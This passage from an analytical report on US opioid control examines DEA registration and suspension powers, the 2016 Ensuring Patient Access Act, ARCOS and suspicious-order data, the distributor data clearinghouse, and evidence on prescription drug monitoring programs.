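Control of a registration could also change without the DEA knowing. If one corporation bought another that owned a pharmacy, the pharmacy kept its registration, and the new owner could order oxycodone without applying for a new one.

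Field offices had little time to look further because headquarters gave each of them a yearly plan of scheduled inspections and judged them on whether they completed it. From 2013 to 2016, one division ran its own operation against pharmacies that dispensed unusually large amounts. It got 134 registrations surrendered and began proceedings against 24 pharmacies. The manager told the auditors that her superiors did not appreciate this work and just wanted the plan completed. The DEA made the plans more flexible in September 2018.

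A year later the DEA agreed with the Inspector General's recommendation to require criminal background investigations of all new applicants. Such investigations could expose applicants who hide a conviction, but not a doctor who turns to crime after registering, so the DEA would still need a way to remove registrants.

### Reapplying the next day

A registrant who surrenders a DEA registration or has it revoked can apply for a new one the next day. To deny the application, the DEA must start formal proceedings, offer a hearing and prove that the applicant should not be registered, so investigators may have to make much the same case twice.

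A DEA lawyer told the auditors about one field division that had spent years on a revocation and was "worn out" when the registrant reapplied. The division considered settling for a memorandum of agreement, a written contract between the DEA and a registrant. In another case, a doctor whose registration the DEA had revoked for serious misconduct moved to another state and applied there. The lawyer said the local division made "a terrible mistake" by giving him a new registration despite concerns raised by the division that had handled the revocation.

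A third case, involving a dentist, is harder to judge. He had a 25-year history of substance abuse and had twice surrendered both his professional licence and his DEA registration. He had allegedly bought cocaine and heroin and, after a felony conviction, a gun from an undercover officer. He also tested positive for marijuana on an initial drug test. An investigator asked DEA lawyers to oppose his new application, but they declined because the misconduct was more than five years old. The DEA registered him under a memorandum of agreement.

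The lawyers were reasonably concerned about relying on old offences, since people recover from addiction. A permanent ban would also remove some doctors and dentists who could now practise safely. Still, two surrenders and a failed drug test seem like good grounds for at least holding a hearing.

The Inspector General suggested that staff who approve such an application should have the person's full history and explain in writing what has changed. He did not propose a ban. Under his suggestion, the second division would have had to answer the first division's concerns before registering the doctor who moved.

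### A stricter registration for online prescribing

Congress provided for a more selective kind of registration in the Ryan Haight Act of 2008. The act is named after an 18-year-old who died from an overdose of Vicodin, a hydrocodone medicine he had obtained from an online pharmacy on a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him in person. It generally requires at least one in-person examination before a doctor prescribes a controlled drug over the internet, with exceptions, including one for doctors with a special DEA registration.

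The DEA took 18 years to create that registration. In March 2020, because of the COVID-19 pandemic, it temporarily let doctors prescribe to patients they had seen only remotely, and it extended this permission four times, according to DEA (2026). The agency's administrator signed the permanent rule on November 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) creates one registration for drugs in Schedules III to V and an advanced one that adds Schedule II, which includes oxycodone. Both cover patients the prescriber has never examined in person. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) lists the seven specialties that qualify for the advanced registration: psychiatry, hospice, palliative care, long-term care, pediatrics, neurology and oncology. A pain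 clinic doctor outside those fields could not use it to prescribe oxycodone to a patient seen only by video.

Prescribers will generally also need a DEA telemedicine registration for each state where they treat patients, at $55 per state. They must check the prescription monitoring databases of the patient's state, their own state and certain others. The DEA had proposed a nationwide check but concluded that it would not be feasible. It also dropped a proposal to stop doctors from issuing more than half of their Schedule II prescriptions by telemedicine.

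Another abandoned proposal would have required telemedicine platforms to register. These companies connect patients with doctors and may influence how long appointments last and how doctors are paid, much as Christopher George did at American Pain. The DEA can revoke the registrations of a platform's doctors, and prosecutors can charge the company. But if the company holds no registration of its own, the DEA has nothing to revoke, and the company can try to recruit other doctors.

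Some of the safeguards will take effect slowly. Pharmacies must start reporting data on these prescriptions in January 2028, and prescribers in January 2032. The DEA expects to open applications by June 15, 2027, and clinicians who apply by August 15 may keep prescribing by telemedicine while they wait for a decision.

### Two ways to remove a registrant

The DEA usually starts the removal process with an order to show cause, in which it sets out its case and asks the registrant to explain why it should keep its registration. The registrant can keep working in the meantime. Under an immediate suspension order (ISO), the registrant must stop handling controlled drugs at once, before any hearing, and the order stays in force until the DEA reaches a final decision. The agency may issue an ISO only if there is an "imminent danger to the public health or safety".

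Suppose the DEA serves a pharmacy with an order to show cause on February 1. The pharmacy has 30 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who recommends a decision to the DEA's administrator. If the judge finishes at the end of August, the case then waits for the administrator's decision. That took 302 days on average between fiscal years 2010 and 2017, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, so the pharmacy could go on selling oxycodone until late June of the following year.

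If the DEA had used an ISO, the pharmacy would have stopped selling oxycodone on February 1. But an innocent pharmacy would have gone almost 17 months without those sales before the DEA cleared it, and might have closed by then. Slow decisions therefore give a guilty registrant too much time to keep selling under an order to show cause, and they make an ISO too harsh on an innocent one.

In 2014 the DEA set guidelines of 180 days for its administrator to decide these cases and 360 days for the whole process. Of the next 110 show-cause cases that reached a final decision, 27 missed the guidelines. The average wait for the administrator's decision fell from 440 days in 2011 to 103 in 2017, but the 2017 figure comes from only four cases and excludes any still pending.

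Most registrants who lose their registrations do so without a contested hearing, because the DEA encourages them to surrender voluntarily. Ashley told the Senate that surrenders, show-cause orders and ISOs together had ended about 980 registrations a year since fiscal year 2011, and that ISOs made up less than 3% of the total. ISOs could therefore fall without many fewer people losing their registrations. A fall could still matter, because an ISO is the DEA's next step when a registrant refuses to surrender in an urgent case, and the threat of one probably persuades some registrants to surrender.

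### What Congress changed in 2016

U.S. Congress' *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016* (2016) changed the rules for both kinds of order. The CSA already required an "imminent danger" for an ISO but did not define the phrase. Under the new definition, the DEA must show "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" that, without an immediate suspension, someone will die, be badly hurt or misuse a controlled drug. The threat must result from the registrant's failure to guard against diversion or meet its other legal obligations.

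The definition is easiest to meet in a case like American Pain. If undercover agents bought oxycodone from a doctor last week, and the waiting room is full again today, people will probably misuse the drug unless the DEA acts. Likely abuse of a controlled drug meets the definition, so the agency does not have to predict a death.

Immediate suspension is harder to justify for a distributor. Suppose a wholesaler has failed to report suspicious orders for two years. Its tablets reach users only after a pharmacist dispenses them, and the worst shipments may be months old. When DEA agents arrive, the company can stop supplying its most suspicious customers and argue that no immediate threat remains. The DEA would then have to show that the rest of the company's business was dangerous enough to stop that day.

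The act also changed orders to show cause. They must now cite the specific laws that the registrant allegedly broke and tell the registrant that it can submit a corrective action plan. The DEA has to consider the plan and decide whether to drop or postpone the case. This part of the act does not apply to ISOs.

### Supporters and critics

Representative Tom Marino of Pennsylvania sponsored the bill in the House, and Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah in the Senate. Drug distributors and pharmacy chains supported it. The Senate passed it on March 17, 2016, the House passed it on April 12, and President Obama signed it a week later. Both chambers passed it by unanimous consent, which can be used only if no member objects, so there was no recorded vote.

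The act drew little public attention until October 2017, when The Washington Post and the CBS program 60 Minutes published a joint investigation of it. Rannazzisi, who had left the DEA by then, told 60 Minutes that the law "restricts or prevents us from filing immediate suspension orders". Marino, then President Trump's choice to lead national drug policy, withdrew within days.

Critics also cited a law review article in which John Mulrooney, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, and Katherine Legel argued that the new definition made it nearly impossible for the agency to suspend a drug company immediately. Mulrooney's view deserves some weight because he heard these cases, but he and Legel were predicting the law's effects from its wording.

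Patient groups defended the act. In *Testimony of Jan Favero Chambers*, Chambers (2017) told the Senate on behalf of the National Fibromyalgia & Chronic Pain Association that doctors were leaving pain care because they could not tell what the DEA expected of them. She argued that many more would stop prescribing if Congress repealed the act. She took a different lesson from Mulrooney and Legel's article, which was that the DEA set too much of its policy through individual cases and so left registrants unsure what it required. Masters had made a similar complaint about the duty not to ship suspicious orders.

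Chambers also described what happens to patients when their supply stops suddenly. In a December 2013 survey of independent pharmacists, about 75% of respondents said stopped shipments had disrupted their orders of controlled drugs at least three times in the previous 18 months. Among the affected pharmacies, 89% had received no warning. The pharmacists' association that ran the survey had an interest in the result, and pharmacists with supply problems may have been more likely to answer, but the survey is still reasonable evidence that some patients had trouble getting medicine.

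It is weaker evidence for the act, which did not regulate wholesalers' decisions to stop a shipment. The act could help only indirectly, if wholesalers that worried less about suspension became slower to cut off pharmacies.

Two raids that Chambers described have the same weakness. DEA agents raided the Utah pain clinic of Lynn Webster in 2013, and the investigation ended four years later without charges. In November 2017, 19 months after the act became law, agents searched the home and offices of Forest Tennant, a California pain specialist with about 150 patients. The act changed the rules for suspending and revoking registrations, but it did not stop agents from searching a clinic and taking its records.

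### Whether the act caused the fall in suspensions

The figures below for 2008 to 2017 come from the Inspector General's analysis, and those for 2018 and 2019 come from the DEA's reply to it. Federal fiscal years run from October to September, so the act took effect about halfway through fiscal year 2016.

| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
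| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |
| 2018 | 20 | 71 |
| 2019 (to September 12) | 28 | 72 |

The act cannot have caused the collapse, because ISOs fell from 59 in 2011 to five in 2015, before it passed. Lobbying for the change began earlier, and Marino introduced a version of the bill in 2014. Pressure from the industry or Congress may have made DEA officials more cautious before the law changed. But ISOs had already fallen to 14 in fiscal year 2013, and the Inspector General's conclusions did not list lobbying among the main causes.

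#### The end of the Florida operations

DEA officials pointed out that 2011 and 2012 were unusual years because the agency was closing Florida's pill mills. Its two Pill Nation operations alone produced ISOs against 63 registrations. The national count of ISOs was bound to fall once those operations ended.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General counted 142 ISOs from 2010 to 2012, 65 of them in Florida. From 2013 to 2017 the DEA issued 43, only one of them in Florida. The end of the Florida surge accounts for a little over half of the drop in the yearly average, but ISOs also fell by about two thirds in the rest of the country, from about 26 a year to about eight.

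A single ISO in Florida in five years is also surprisingly low. Pill mills still operated in the state, including the Tampa clinic that hired Medardo Santos in 2014. A senior DEA lawyer agreed that the number seemed low but said the field offices had not sent him cases that justified more.

#### The Cardinal Health case

Some of the remaining drop may stem from a case that the DEA won. On February 3, 2012, a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked an ISO against Cardinal Health because he could not tell from the government's evidence how the company posed an imminent threat. Government lawyers returned on February 29 with more evidence, and the judge let the DEA enforce the order.

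According to a lawyer who defended the case and later joined the DEA, the judge said he would never have blocked the ISO if he had seen all the evidence at the start. The lawyer also recalled the judge complaining that the "DEA is cutting corners" in its presentations to the court. A DEA manager who worked on the case said the agency's use of ISOs began to slow afterwards.

The timing fits, since the largest fall came in the next fiscal year. Orders to show cause also give this explanation some support. They fell until 2014, then recovered to 62 in 2015 while ISOs stayed rare, as one would expect if the DEA had become especially worried about defending suspensions in court. But the account of the judge's remarks is second-hand, and agency lawyers had an interest in presenting their caution as something a court had demanded.

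The judge's demand was reasonable, because an ISO can stop a company's business before the company has had a hearing. But investigators need time to build a fuller file, and a dangerous registrant keeps operating while they do it.

#### Conflict between lawyers and investigators

DEA investigators gather the evidence, but the agency's lawyers decide whether it is strong enough. Robert Patterson, a former acting administrator, told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that relations between the two groups had historically been "toxic".

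In March 2015 investigators asked for an immediate suspension order against a 62-year-old California doctor. They had photographs and text messages showing that he was giving opioids to three addicted patients, all in their early to mid twenties, in exchange for sex. Two months later the lawyers replied that the file lacked the prescriptions and patient records needed to prove improper prescribing. The investigators' supervisor felt that the lawyers had harshly criticized the case, and took it to federal prosecutors instead. The doctor pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 30 months, but he did not surrender his DEA registration until November 2016, 20 months after the request.

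The investigators' anger is understandable, and so is the lawyers' position so soon after the Cardinal case, but the lawyers could have helped the investigators get the missing records quickly. Both sides seem to have let the matter drop. The lawyers said they heard nothing more for about 14 months.

In a second case, a DEA agent said that lawyers kept losing his evidence against a doctor whose patients had allegedly died of overdoses. The dispute began in September 2016 and delayed the case by more than a year. The lawyers' section chief acknowledged poor communication but said that a parallel criminal investigation and problems with expert witnesses might also have caused delays.

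The DEA objected that the Inspector General had made too much of this conflict. It had supplied files on 992 cases, and the report discussed two. Its lawyers had also turned down 9.7% of cases in fiscal years 2010 to 2013 but only 4% in the next four years. If obstructive lawyers had caused the fall in ISOs, one might expect their rejection rate to have risen.

That reply is only partly convincing. Lawyers and investigators told the auditors that field staff had become reluctant to propose ISOs at all, and the lawyers' rejection rate does not include cases that were never sent to them. The interviews are therefore better evidence on this point than the files, although they cannot show how many ISOs the DEA would otherwise have issued.

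#### Other causes

The DEA gave several other explanations for the drop in ISOs. Opioid prescribing had been declining since 2012, though it fell gradually, while ISOs fell by nearly 70% in a single year. Federal prosecutors sometimes asked the agency to delay a suspension while they pursued a criminal case. Many investigators also had too little training in the suspension process.

The DEA had also decided in 2011 and 2012 to concentrate on suppliers, and a case against a supplier takes more work than a case against one doctor. This probably reduced the number of ISOs. A lower count would matter less if each case stopped more pills, but the agency has not shown that this happened. McKesson's Aurora warehouse, for example, kept its registration throughout a long investigation.

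### How the act worked afterwards

The act's new definition did not prevent the DEA from issuing ISOs. By December 2017, about 20 months after the act became law, the agency had issued nine under the new definition, according to Ashley. That is five to six a year, compared with six or seven in fiscal years 2014 and 2015. The DEA then issued 20 in 2018 and 28 in most of 2019, as many as in all of 2009.

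These numbers do not rule out an effect from the act. The DEA might have issued 40 ISOs in 2019 under the old law. By then it had also introduced joint calls between lawyers and investigators at the start of each case and expanded training for field staff. Those reforms could have masked some harm caused by the act.

Patterson saw one practical difficulty with the new definition. Investigators had to send evidence to the lawyers promptly, because if the harm was a year old they could not show an immediate threat and would have to use an order to show cause instead. The DEA had run into this problem under the old law too. In its reply to the Inspector General, it apparently said it had not suspended the California doctor in 2015 because investigators had waited more than a year after the alleged misconduct.

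The corrective action plans changed little in the early cases. Ashley testified that the DEA had issued 100 orders to show cause since the act passed. Eleven registrants submitted plans, and the DEA did not drop or postpone any of those cases. Registrants could already present evidence that they had reformed, so she described the plans as an extra layer in an existing process. Critics had feared that companies would escape punishment by promising to improve, but none had by the end of 2017. There is also little sign that the plans helped honest registrants settle their problems with the agency.

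The critics' argument is strongest for distributors, but the yearly totals are a poor test of it. The DEA issued 104 ISOs in 2011 and 2012, all but four of them against practitioners and pharmacies, so the act could have ended suspensions of distributors entirely without changing the total much. Suspending one distributor may also matter more than suspending dozens of doctors, because a distributor can supply hundreds of pharmacies.

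The DEA did try to suspend a distributor under the new definition. In May 2018 it issued an ISO to Morris & Dickson, a wholesaler in Louisiana, but withdrew it after a federal judge temporarily blocked it. The agency then took the slower route of seeking to revoke the company's registration. An administrative law judge recommended revocation in 2019, but the DEA did not order it until May 2023. One case cannot establish that the new definition caused the suspension to fail, especially since a judge had also blocked the Cardinal order under the old law. The definition had nothing to do with the four-year wait between the recommendation and the revocation order.

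Ashley told senators that the 2016 act had not eliminated the DEA's authority, but that the agency supported a revision that would help it stop "bad actors" more effectively. A repeal bill that Senator Claire McCaskill had introduced in October 2017 did not pass. The SUPPORT Act of 2018 changed the rules on quotas and suspicious orders, but the 2016 definition was still the test for an ISO when the Inspector General published his audit in September 2019. The DEA has continued to suspend registrants since then, including Aspire RX, the Philadelphia pharmacy with the missing oxycodone, in April 2025.

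## Order records: who held the data and who read it

Before the DEA can suspend a pharmacy or investigate a wholesaler, it has to pick that business out from all its other registrants. Purchase records are a good place to start. Companies send the agency transaction records, which cover every shipment, and exception reports, which cover only the orders that someone at the company judged suspicious.

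A full set of transaction records will include the worst pharmacy in the state, but an investigator has to find it among millions of ordinary sales. An exception report identifies a problem directly. But if a company files few or none, the DEA can't tell whether its customers were honest or its staff weren't looking. McKesson's Aurora warehouse reported 16 suspicious orders in five years, which could in principle have been because its customers were honest.

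### What ARCOS holds

Manufacturers and distributors report their sales and purchases to the DEA's transaction database, the Automated Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS), so the agency can follow a drug from the factory to the pharmacy, hospital or doctor that bought it. ARCOS does not show who wrote a prescription or who took the tablets. Separate state databases cover that information.

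About 1,250 businesses report more than 72 million transactions a year, according to *Drug Control* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the data arrived slowly. Some companies filed monthly and others quarterly, so DEA staff could not assemble a full year of data until the following year, and a problem that began in 2018 might not show up until 2019. The official who prepared "targeting packages", which point field investigators to unusual buyers, said he could not produce the 2017 packages until some time in 2018.

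ARCOS also left out some drugs. It covered everything in Schedules I and II and the opioids in Schedule III, with some exceptions, but none of the opioids in Schedules IV and V. The auditors counted as many as nine missing opioid compounds, sold under more than 20 brand names. One was tramadol, a painkiller that Florida medical examiners had detected in 949 people who died of overdoses, though it did not necessarily cause all of those deaths. Distributors did not have to report sales of benzodiazepines either, so the DEA could not use ARCOS to look for pharmacies buying the whole "trinity".

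These gaps explain little of what happened in Kermit or Williamson. ARCOS covered both oxycodone and hydrocodone. A year's delay would let a clinic that opened and closed within months escape notice, but Sav-Rite bought extraordinary amounts from 2006 onwards. The DEA should have had complete figures for 2006 sometime in 2007, and the pharmacy's enormous orders continued long after that.

### The missing suspicious-order reports

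The reports of suspicious orders were much less complete. The DEA set up its Suspicious Orders Reporting System in 2008, but when the Inspector General's staff examined this central database, they found reports from only eight of the roughly 1,400 manufacturers and distributors required to file them. All eight had broken DEA rules before and had signed agreements to report to headquarters.

Everyone else reported to a local field office, as the regulation then required, and the DEA had no procedure for adding those reports to the database. Headquarters told the auditors that the field offices kept the reports, but staff at several offices did not know they were supposed to keep them and could not find them when the auditors asked. Field staff had no access to the central database until 2017, and one manager called it a "joke".

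This makes Cardinal's complaint about not knowing what became of its reports seem fairer. The DEA was punishing companies for not sending reports when it could not locate the ones it had received. The punishments were still defensible, because a company that never reports has probably not examined its orders, and most of the DEA's major cases against distributors relied on the reports or their absence. But the reports served mainly as evidence against the companies that should have written them, and did little to warn the DEA about pharmacies.

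### What the DEA did with the records it had

GAO counted at least 1.5 million suspicious-order reports in the DEA's electronic systems since 2014. The true total was higher by an unknown amount, because some field offices kept their reports on paper. Few companies filed electronically, so some must have sent a very large number of reports.

DEA officials said they rarely used the reports to find new suspects. Many came from companies whose computers flagged every order above a fixed limit, and these reports gave no other reason for suspicion. Such a report adds little to a transaction record, since nobody has judged whether the order is suspicious. But one field office called one company's reports "spot on", because that company had visited its customers and sent the DEA what it found.

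GAO's interviews covered only eight of the 23 field divisions, and the auditors did not treat them as representative. Two offices said they had opened a criminal investigation in the past year mainly because of a suspicious-order report. One had done this once, and the other guessed between one and three times. Three offices had not done it.

The DEA made more use of ARCOS. Its analysts looked for pharmacies that bought unusually large amounts and compared them with nearby competitors, and each quarter a computer program compared an area's purchases with its population. But much of the work supported inspections that the agency had already scheduled. Field offices sent the ARCOS unit about 800 requests in 2018, about 480 of them to check whether a company's reported sales and purchases matched its trading partners' reports. That check can expose false records, but not a distributor that accurately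 records huge sales to a pill mill.

GAO wanted the DEA to routinely run automated searches, such as for areas where drug shipments were rising while prescriptions were flat. DEA officials were interested but said they needed more staff, including data scientists.

Most of the industry groups GAO interviewed saw little value in reporting suspicious orders in real time, and a pharmacists' representative said that "trends don't happen in a day". The industry had an interest in avoiding a new burden, but the long histories of Sav-Rite and Platte Valley support the representative's point.

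### Three distributors and one pharmacy

Some patterns do not appear in any single distributor's records. Suppose a pharmacy buys 7,500 oxycodone tablets a month from each of three distributors, and each distributor has set its limit at 8,000. Each sees a steady customer at 94% of its limit, so none of them holds an order or writes a report. The pharmacy receives 22,500 tablets a month, nearly three times the limit each distributor set.

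This pattern produces no suspicious-order reports, so collecting reports better would not reveal it. It appears only when someone adds up the ordinary transactions, and for years only the DEA could do that. McKesson's chief executive, John Hammergren, testified to Congress in 2018 that only the DEA had "visibility over the entire landscape". The year before, a distributors' trade association had asked the Justice Department for ARCOS totals with competitors' names removed.

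The request was reasonable. Pharmacies often use several suppliers for innocent reasons, such as better prices or protection against shortages, so a distributor can't treat a second supplier as proof of wrongdoing. With the total, it would at least know when to ask questions.

The argument is much weaker as a defence of what distributors had done, because McKesson and H.D. Smith did not need to know what their competitors were selling. McKesson's own sales records already contained a warning about Platte Valley, and H.D. Smith's file contained one about Sav-Rite.

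### The DEA's lookup tool

The DEA gave distributors a first version of an ARCOS search tool in February 2018. That October, the SUPPORT Act required the agency to tell them how many distributors supplied a given pharmacy or practitioner, and the total quantity and type of opioids that customer received. The DEA released an improved version of the tool in February 2019, covering the previous six months.

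In the example above, any of the three distributors could look up the pharmacy and see that it had three suppliers and had received 135,000 tablets in six months, 45,000 of them from that distributor. It would not learn who the other two were, but it would know that its limit of 8,000 tablets a month did little to restrain the pharmacy.

The 2019 version was awkward to use. A distributor with thousands of customers had to search for them one at a time, and only one employee could log in at once. The tool did not separate the strengths of a drug, although some are abused much more often than others. It counted each warehouse as a supplier, so a pharmacy served by three warehouses of one company looked the same as the pharmacy in the example. DEA officials hesitated to release more detail because distributors might use it to study their competitors' business.

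By May 2021 the DEA had dealt with all the limitations the auditors identified, according to GAO. It had also introduced a system that helps its own staff find geographic trends and outliers in opioid sales. GAO closed its recommendations as implemented, which is good evidence that the tools exist and work better than before. The closure doesn't show how often distributors look up their customers, or whether they refuse more orders as a result.

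### The clearinghouse

The second remedy came from lawsuits. McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen settled with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories, agreeing to pay large sums and to create a shared data clearinghouse run by an independent vendor. The National Association of Attorneys General describes the clearinghouse's purpose as "eliminating blind spots".

*Injunctive Relief* (2022), the part of the settlement that governs the companies' conduct, requires them to send the clearinghouse their sales of both controlled and ordinary medicines. An analyst can then calculate what share of a pharmacy's business is in controlled drugs, which would have exposed Sav-Rite immediately. The companies must also report pharmacies they have dropped or turned away over concerns about controlled drugs. Each distributor gets back totals that hide its competitors' identities,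 while state officials can search the database without limit.

The plan also allows for a second phase in which the clearinghouse could set one limit for a pharmacy across all participating distributors and check each order before it ships. If the limit for the pharmacy in the example were 10,000 tablets, the system would stop that month's second order of 7,500. Each company may decline to take part in this phase.

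The clearinghouse also has limited coverage. The settlement binds only three distributors, and it acknowledges that the clearinghouse's reports may be incomplete if other distributors and pharmacies do not participate. If one of the example's three suppliers were a small regional wholesaler outside the system, the clearinghouse would show only 15,000 tablets a month.

Progress has been slow. The Clearinghouse Advisory Panel's *Controlled Substance Data Clearinghouse* (2022), a request for vendor bids, set a start date of November 1, 2023, and a tentative date of November 2025 for the shared limits. Cencora's *Helping combat the opioid epidemic*, which gives financial figures up to September 2024, reports that the company (formerly AmerisourceBergen) was still working with a vendor to introduce the system in fiscal year 2025. On an undated page, McKesson also writes that the clearinghouse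 "will be used" to collect data. The first phase therefore seems to have started at least a year late, if it has started, and neither company's account shows that the clearinghouse is operating in 2026.

### The 2019 release

The public saw ARCOS in detail only because of a court case. Local governments suing opioid companies had obtained the records as evidence, but a court order kept them secret. The Washington Post and HD Media, which owns the Charleston Gazette-Mail in West Virginia, went to court for access. The DEA argued that publication could harm its investigations, and the companies argued that it would reveal commercial secrets. A federal appeals court ruled in June 2019 that the order was too broad, and the trial judge, Dan Polster, released records for 2006 to 2012 the next month.

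The Post counted about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills over those seven years. Annual shipments rose by half, from 8.4 billion pills to 12.6 billion. The three big wholesalers, together with Walgreens, CVS and Walmart, distributed about three quarters of the total. The reporters also found a belt of Appalachian counties, from West Virginia through Virginia to Kentucky, with exceptionally high numbers of pills per person.

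The national total is a poor measure of diversion because it includes every tablet that a patient took as directed. The local figures are more damning. Reporters in 2019 knew in hindsight which towns to check, but they worked from records that companies had been filing with the DEA all along. The agency could have ranked pharmacies by pills per resident while Sav-Rite was still open.

### Uncollected, unconnected and unused data

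The remedy depends on whether the DEA lacked a record, failed to connect it with others or failed to act on it. For tramadol and benzodiazepines, the agency needed wider reporting rules, and its officials told the Inspector General they wanted them. Since October 2019, the DEA's online form has also required a reason with each suspicious-order report, which adds information nobody had collected before.

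The pharmacy with three suppliers is a different problem, because every sale is already on file and more reporting would only add records. The lookup tool and the clearinghouse are sensible responses, but both still rely on a distributor or an official to check the total and act on it.

Neither remedy was necessary in Kermit, because the wholesaler and the DEA already had the numbers. Better software might have put Sav-Rite at the top of an investigator's list sooner, but the investigator would still have needed time away from scheduled inspections, and then lawyers willing to bring the case.

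The DEA also had little way to tell whether analyzing the data was worth the effort. It counted inspections, fines and outreach events, but GAO found no targets that linked the DEA's analysis of the records to a reduction in diversion. The agency did not track which of its cases had begun with a suspicious-order report.

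## Prescription drug monitoring programs

Prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs) are state databases of the controlled drugs dispensed to each patient. States set them up partly so that doctors could see what a patient was getting from other prescribers.

Every state now has a prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP). Recording prescriptions seems to have changed little in states that didn't require doctors to check the records. Doctor shopping fell in states that did require it, but the evidence that these laws prevented deaths is much weaker.

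### What a doctor can see

When a pharmacy dispenses oxycodone, it sends the state a record of the patient, the prescriber, the drug, the amount and the date. A doctor who looks up the patient sees a list of these prescriptions. A single prescriber and pharmacy over two years would be reassuring, but five prescribers within a few months would give the doctor reason to ask questions or refuse to prescribe.

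The list includes only the sales that pharmacies have already reported. In the early 2010s, Florida gave pharmacies seven days to report a sale, according to *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Prescription Opioid–Related Outcomes in the United States* (Puac-Polanco, Chihuri and colleagues, 2020). If a man filled a prescription for 90 tablets on Monday and the pharmacy reported it on Saturday, a doctor who saw him on Thursday wouldn't see it on the list. Many states have since made pharmacies report more often.

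Other prescriptions may never appear on the list. For years a search usually covered only the doctor's own state, although many states now share data. The list also leaves out methadone that clinics supply to treat addiction, and any pills the patient got from a relative or a dealer.

Doctors have not always been able to search prescription records. The earliest programs relied on carbon copies and mainly served criminal investigators. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) describes states that barred doctors from searching or let them look up only existing patients. Doctors also complained that the programs added paperwork and that prescription histories were hard to interpret.

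### Passive databases, mandates and proactive reports

In a passive program, the state collects the records and lets doctors decide whether to search them. Few doctors did. In the first year of Florida's voluntary program, fewer than one in ten physicians even created a login, although the state was famous for its pill mills. Rhode Island officials estimated that prescribers used the state's database for only 10% of prescriptions two years after gaining access to it.

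A must-access mandate requires prescribers, in defined cases, to check the PDMP before prescribing. When New York introduced one in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000. Some mandates are narrower. Oklahoma's early law applied only to methadone and Louisiana's only to pain clinics. Nevada, Delaware and Ohio required a check only if the doctor suspected the patient. That condition removes much of the benefit, because doctors most need the database when a doctor shopper seems believable.

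Staff in a proactive program look for outliers and send unsolicited reports. They might write to a patient's doctors if the patient has used several prescribers and pharmacies in a short time, takes a very high daily dose, or receives opioids and benzodiazepines together. These reports can reach a doctor who has never logged in. Some programs also report to licensing boards or the police.

A randomised trial described in *Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain*, a review of research on prescribing, gives some support to this approach. The trial's 754 patients had each used at least three prescribers and three pharmacies within three months. Researchers randomly chose half of the patients' doctors and sent them the patients' prescription claims and advice on safer prescribing. Over a year, these doctors' patients had greater reductions than the control group in prescribers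 (24%), pharmacies (16%) and opioid prescriptions (15%). The researchers did not measure overdoses.

### Mandates and doctor shopping

Buchmueller and Carey ran the main test of whether requiring doctors to check the monitoring database makes a difference. They used claims from 2007 to 2013 for a random 5% of people in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans. Ten states had such a requirement by the end of 2013. They compared changes in those states with changes elsewhere, to avoid mistaking a national trend for an effect of the law.

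Buchmueller and Carey found no sign that misuse fell in states that started a PDMP without a mandate. In states with a mandate, the share of opioid users with five or more prescribers in six months fell by 8%, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by 16%. Overlapping prescriptions for the same drug fell by 6%. The share of people taking any opioid fell by only 2.4%, so the mandates affected suspicious patterns more than ordinary use.

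These percentages apply to small groups. About 2.3% of opioid users, or 230 in every 10,000, had five or more prescribers. An 8% fall would bring that to about 212. The drop matters more than its size suggests because one doctor shopper can obtain a lot of pills, but most patients' records contain no sign of doctor shopping.

Several checks support the result. Mandates had no effect on the use of statins or antidepressants, which people rarely collect from many doctors, and dropping any one state from the analysis made little difference. Pharmacy shopping may have started to fall slightly before the mandates took effect, perhaps because doctors were preparing for them. Some patients also appear to have gone to prescribers in other states. The economists found no significant fall in opioid poisonings.

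Wen and colleagues (2019) studied Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, from 2011 to 2016. Fierce Healthcare's *Prescription drug databases lead to fewer opioid-related inpatient stays, ED visits* reports that comprehensive mandates were associated with an 8.92% lower rate of opioid prescriptions, or about 147 per 1,000 enrollees each quarter instead of 161. Opioid-related hospital stays and emergency visits were also lower, which is more encouraging than the Medicare result on poisonings.

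Studies of New York's mandate reached different results. Rasubala, Pernapati and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of a Mandatory Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, examined one urgent dental clinic. Among patients prescribed pain medication, the share who received an opioid fell from 30.6% before the mandate to 14.1% in the first three months afterwards and 9.6% in the next three. But Brown, Riley and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of New York prescription drug monitoring program, I-STOP*, found no associated fall in opioid distribution across the state, although illness from prescription-opioid overdoses levelled off. Dentists can often use other painkillers for a few days of pain, so the clinic may have been able to reduce opioid prescribing unusually easily. The clinic study also had no comparison group.

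### Prescription-opioid deaths

The evidence on deaths is harder to interpret. In *Measuring Relationships Between Proactive Reporting State-level Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs*, Cerdá, Ponicki and colleagues (2020) analysed overdose deaths in 3,109 counties from 2002 to 2016. Three years after a state gave users electronic access to its PDMP, the rate of deaths they classed as prescription-opioid overdoses was 9% lower.

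This fall is weaker evidence of success than it seems, because deaths from the group that includes oxycodone and hydrocodone, the main targets of PDMPs, did not change. The fall was in deaths from methadone and from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, many of which were never recorded in a PDMP. It is hard to see why a database would mainly prevent deaths from drugs it did not record.

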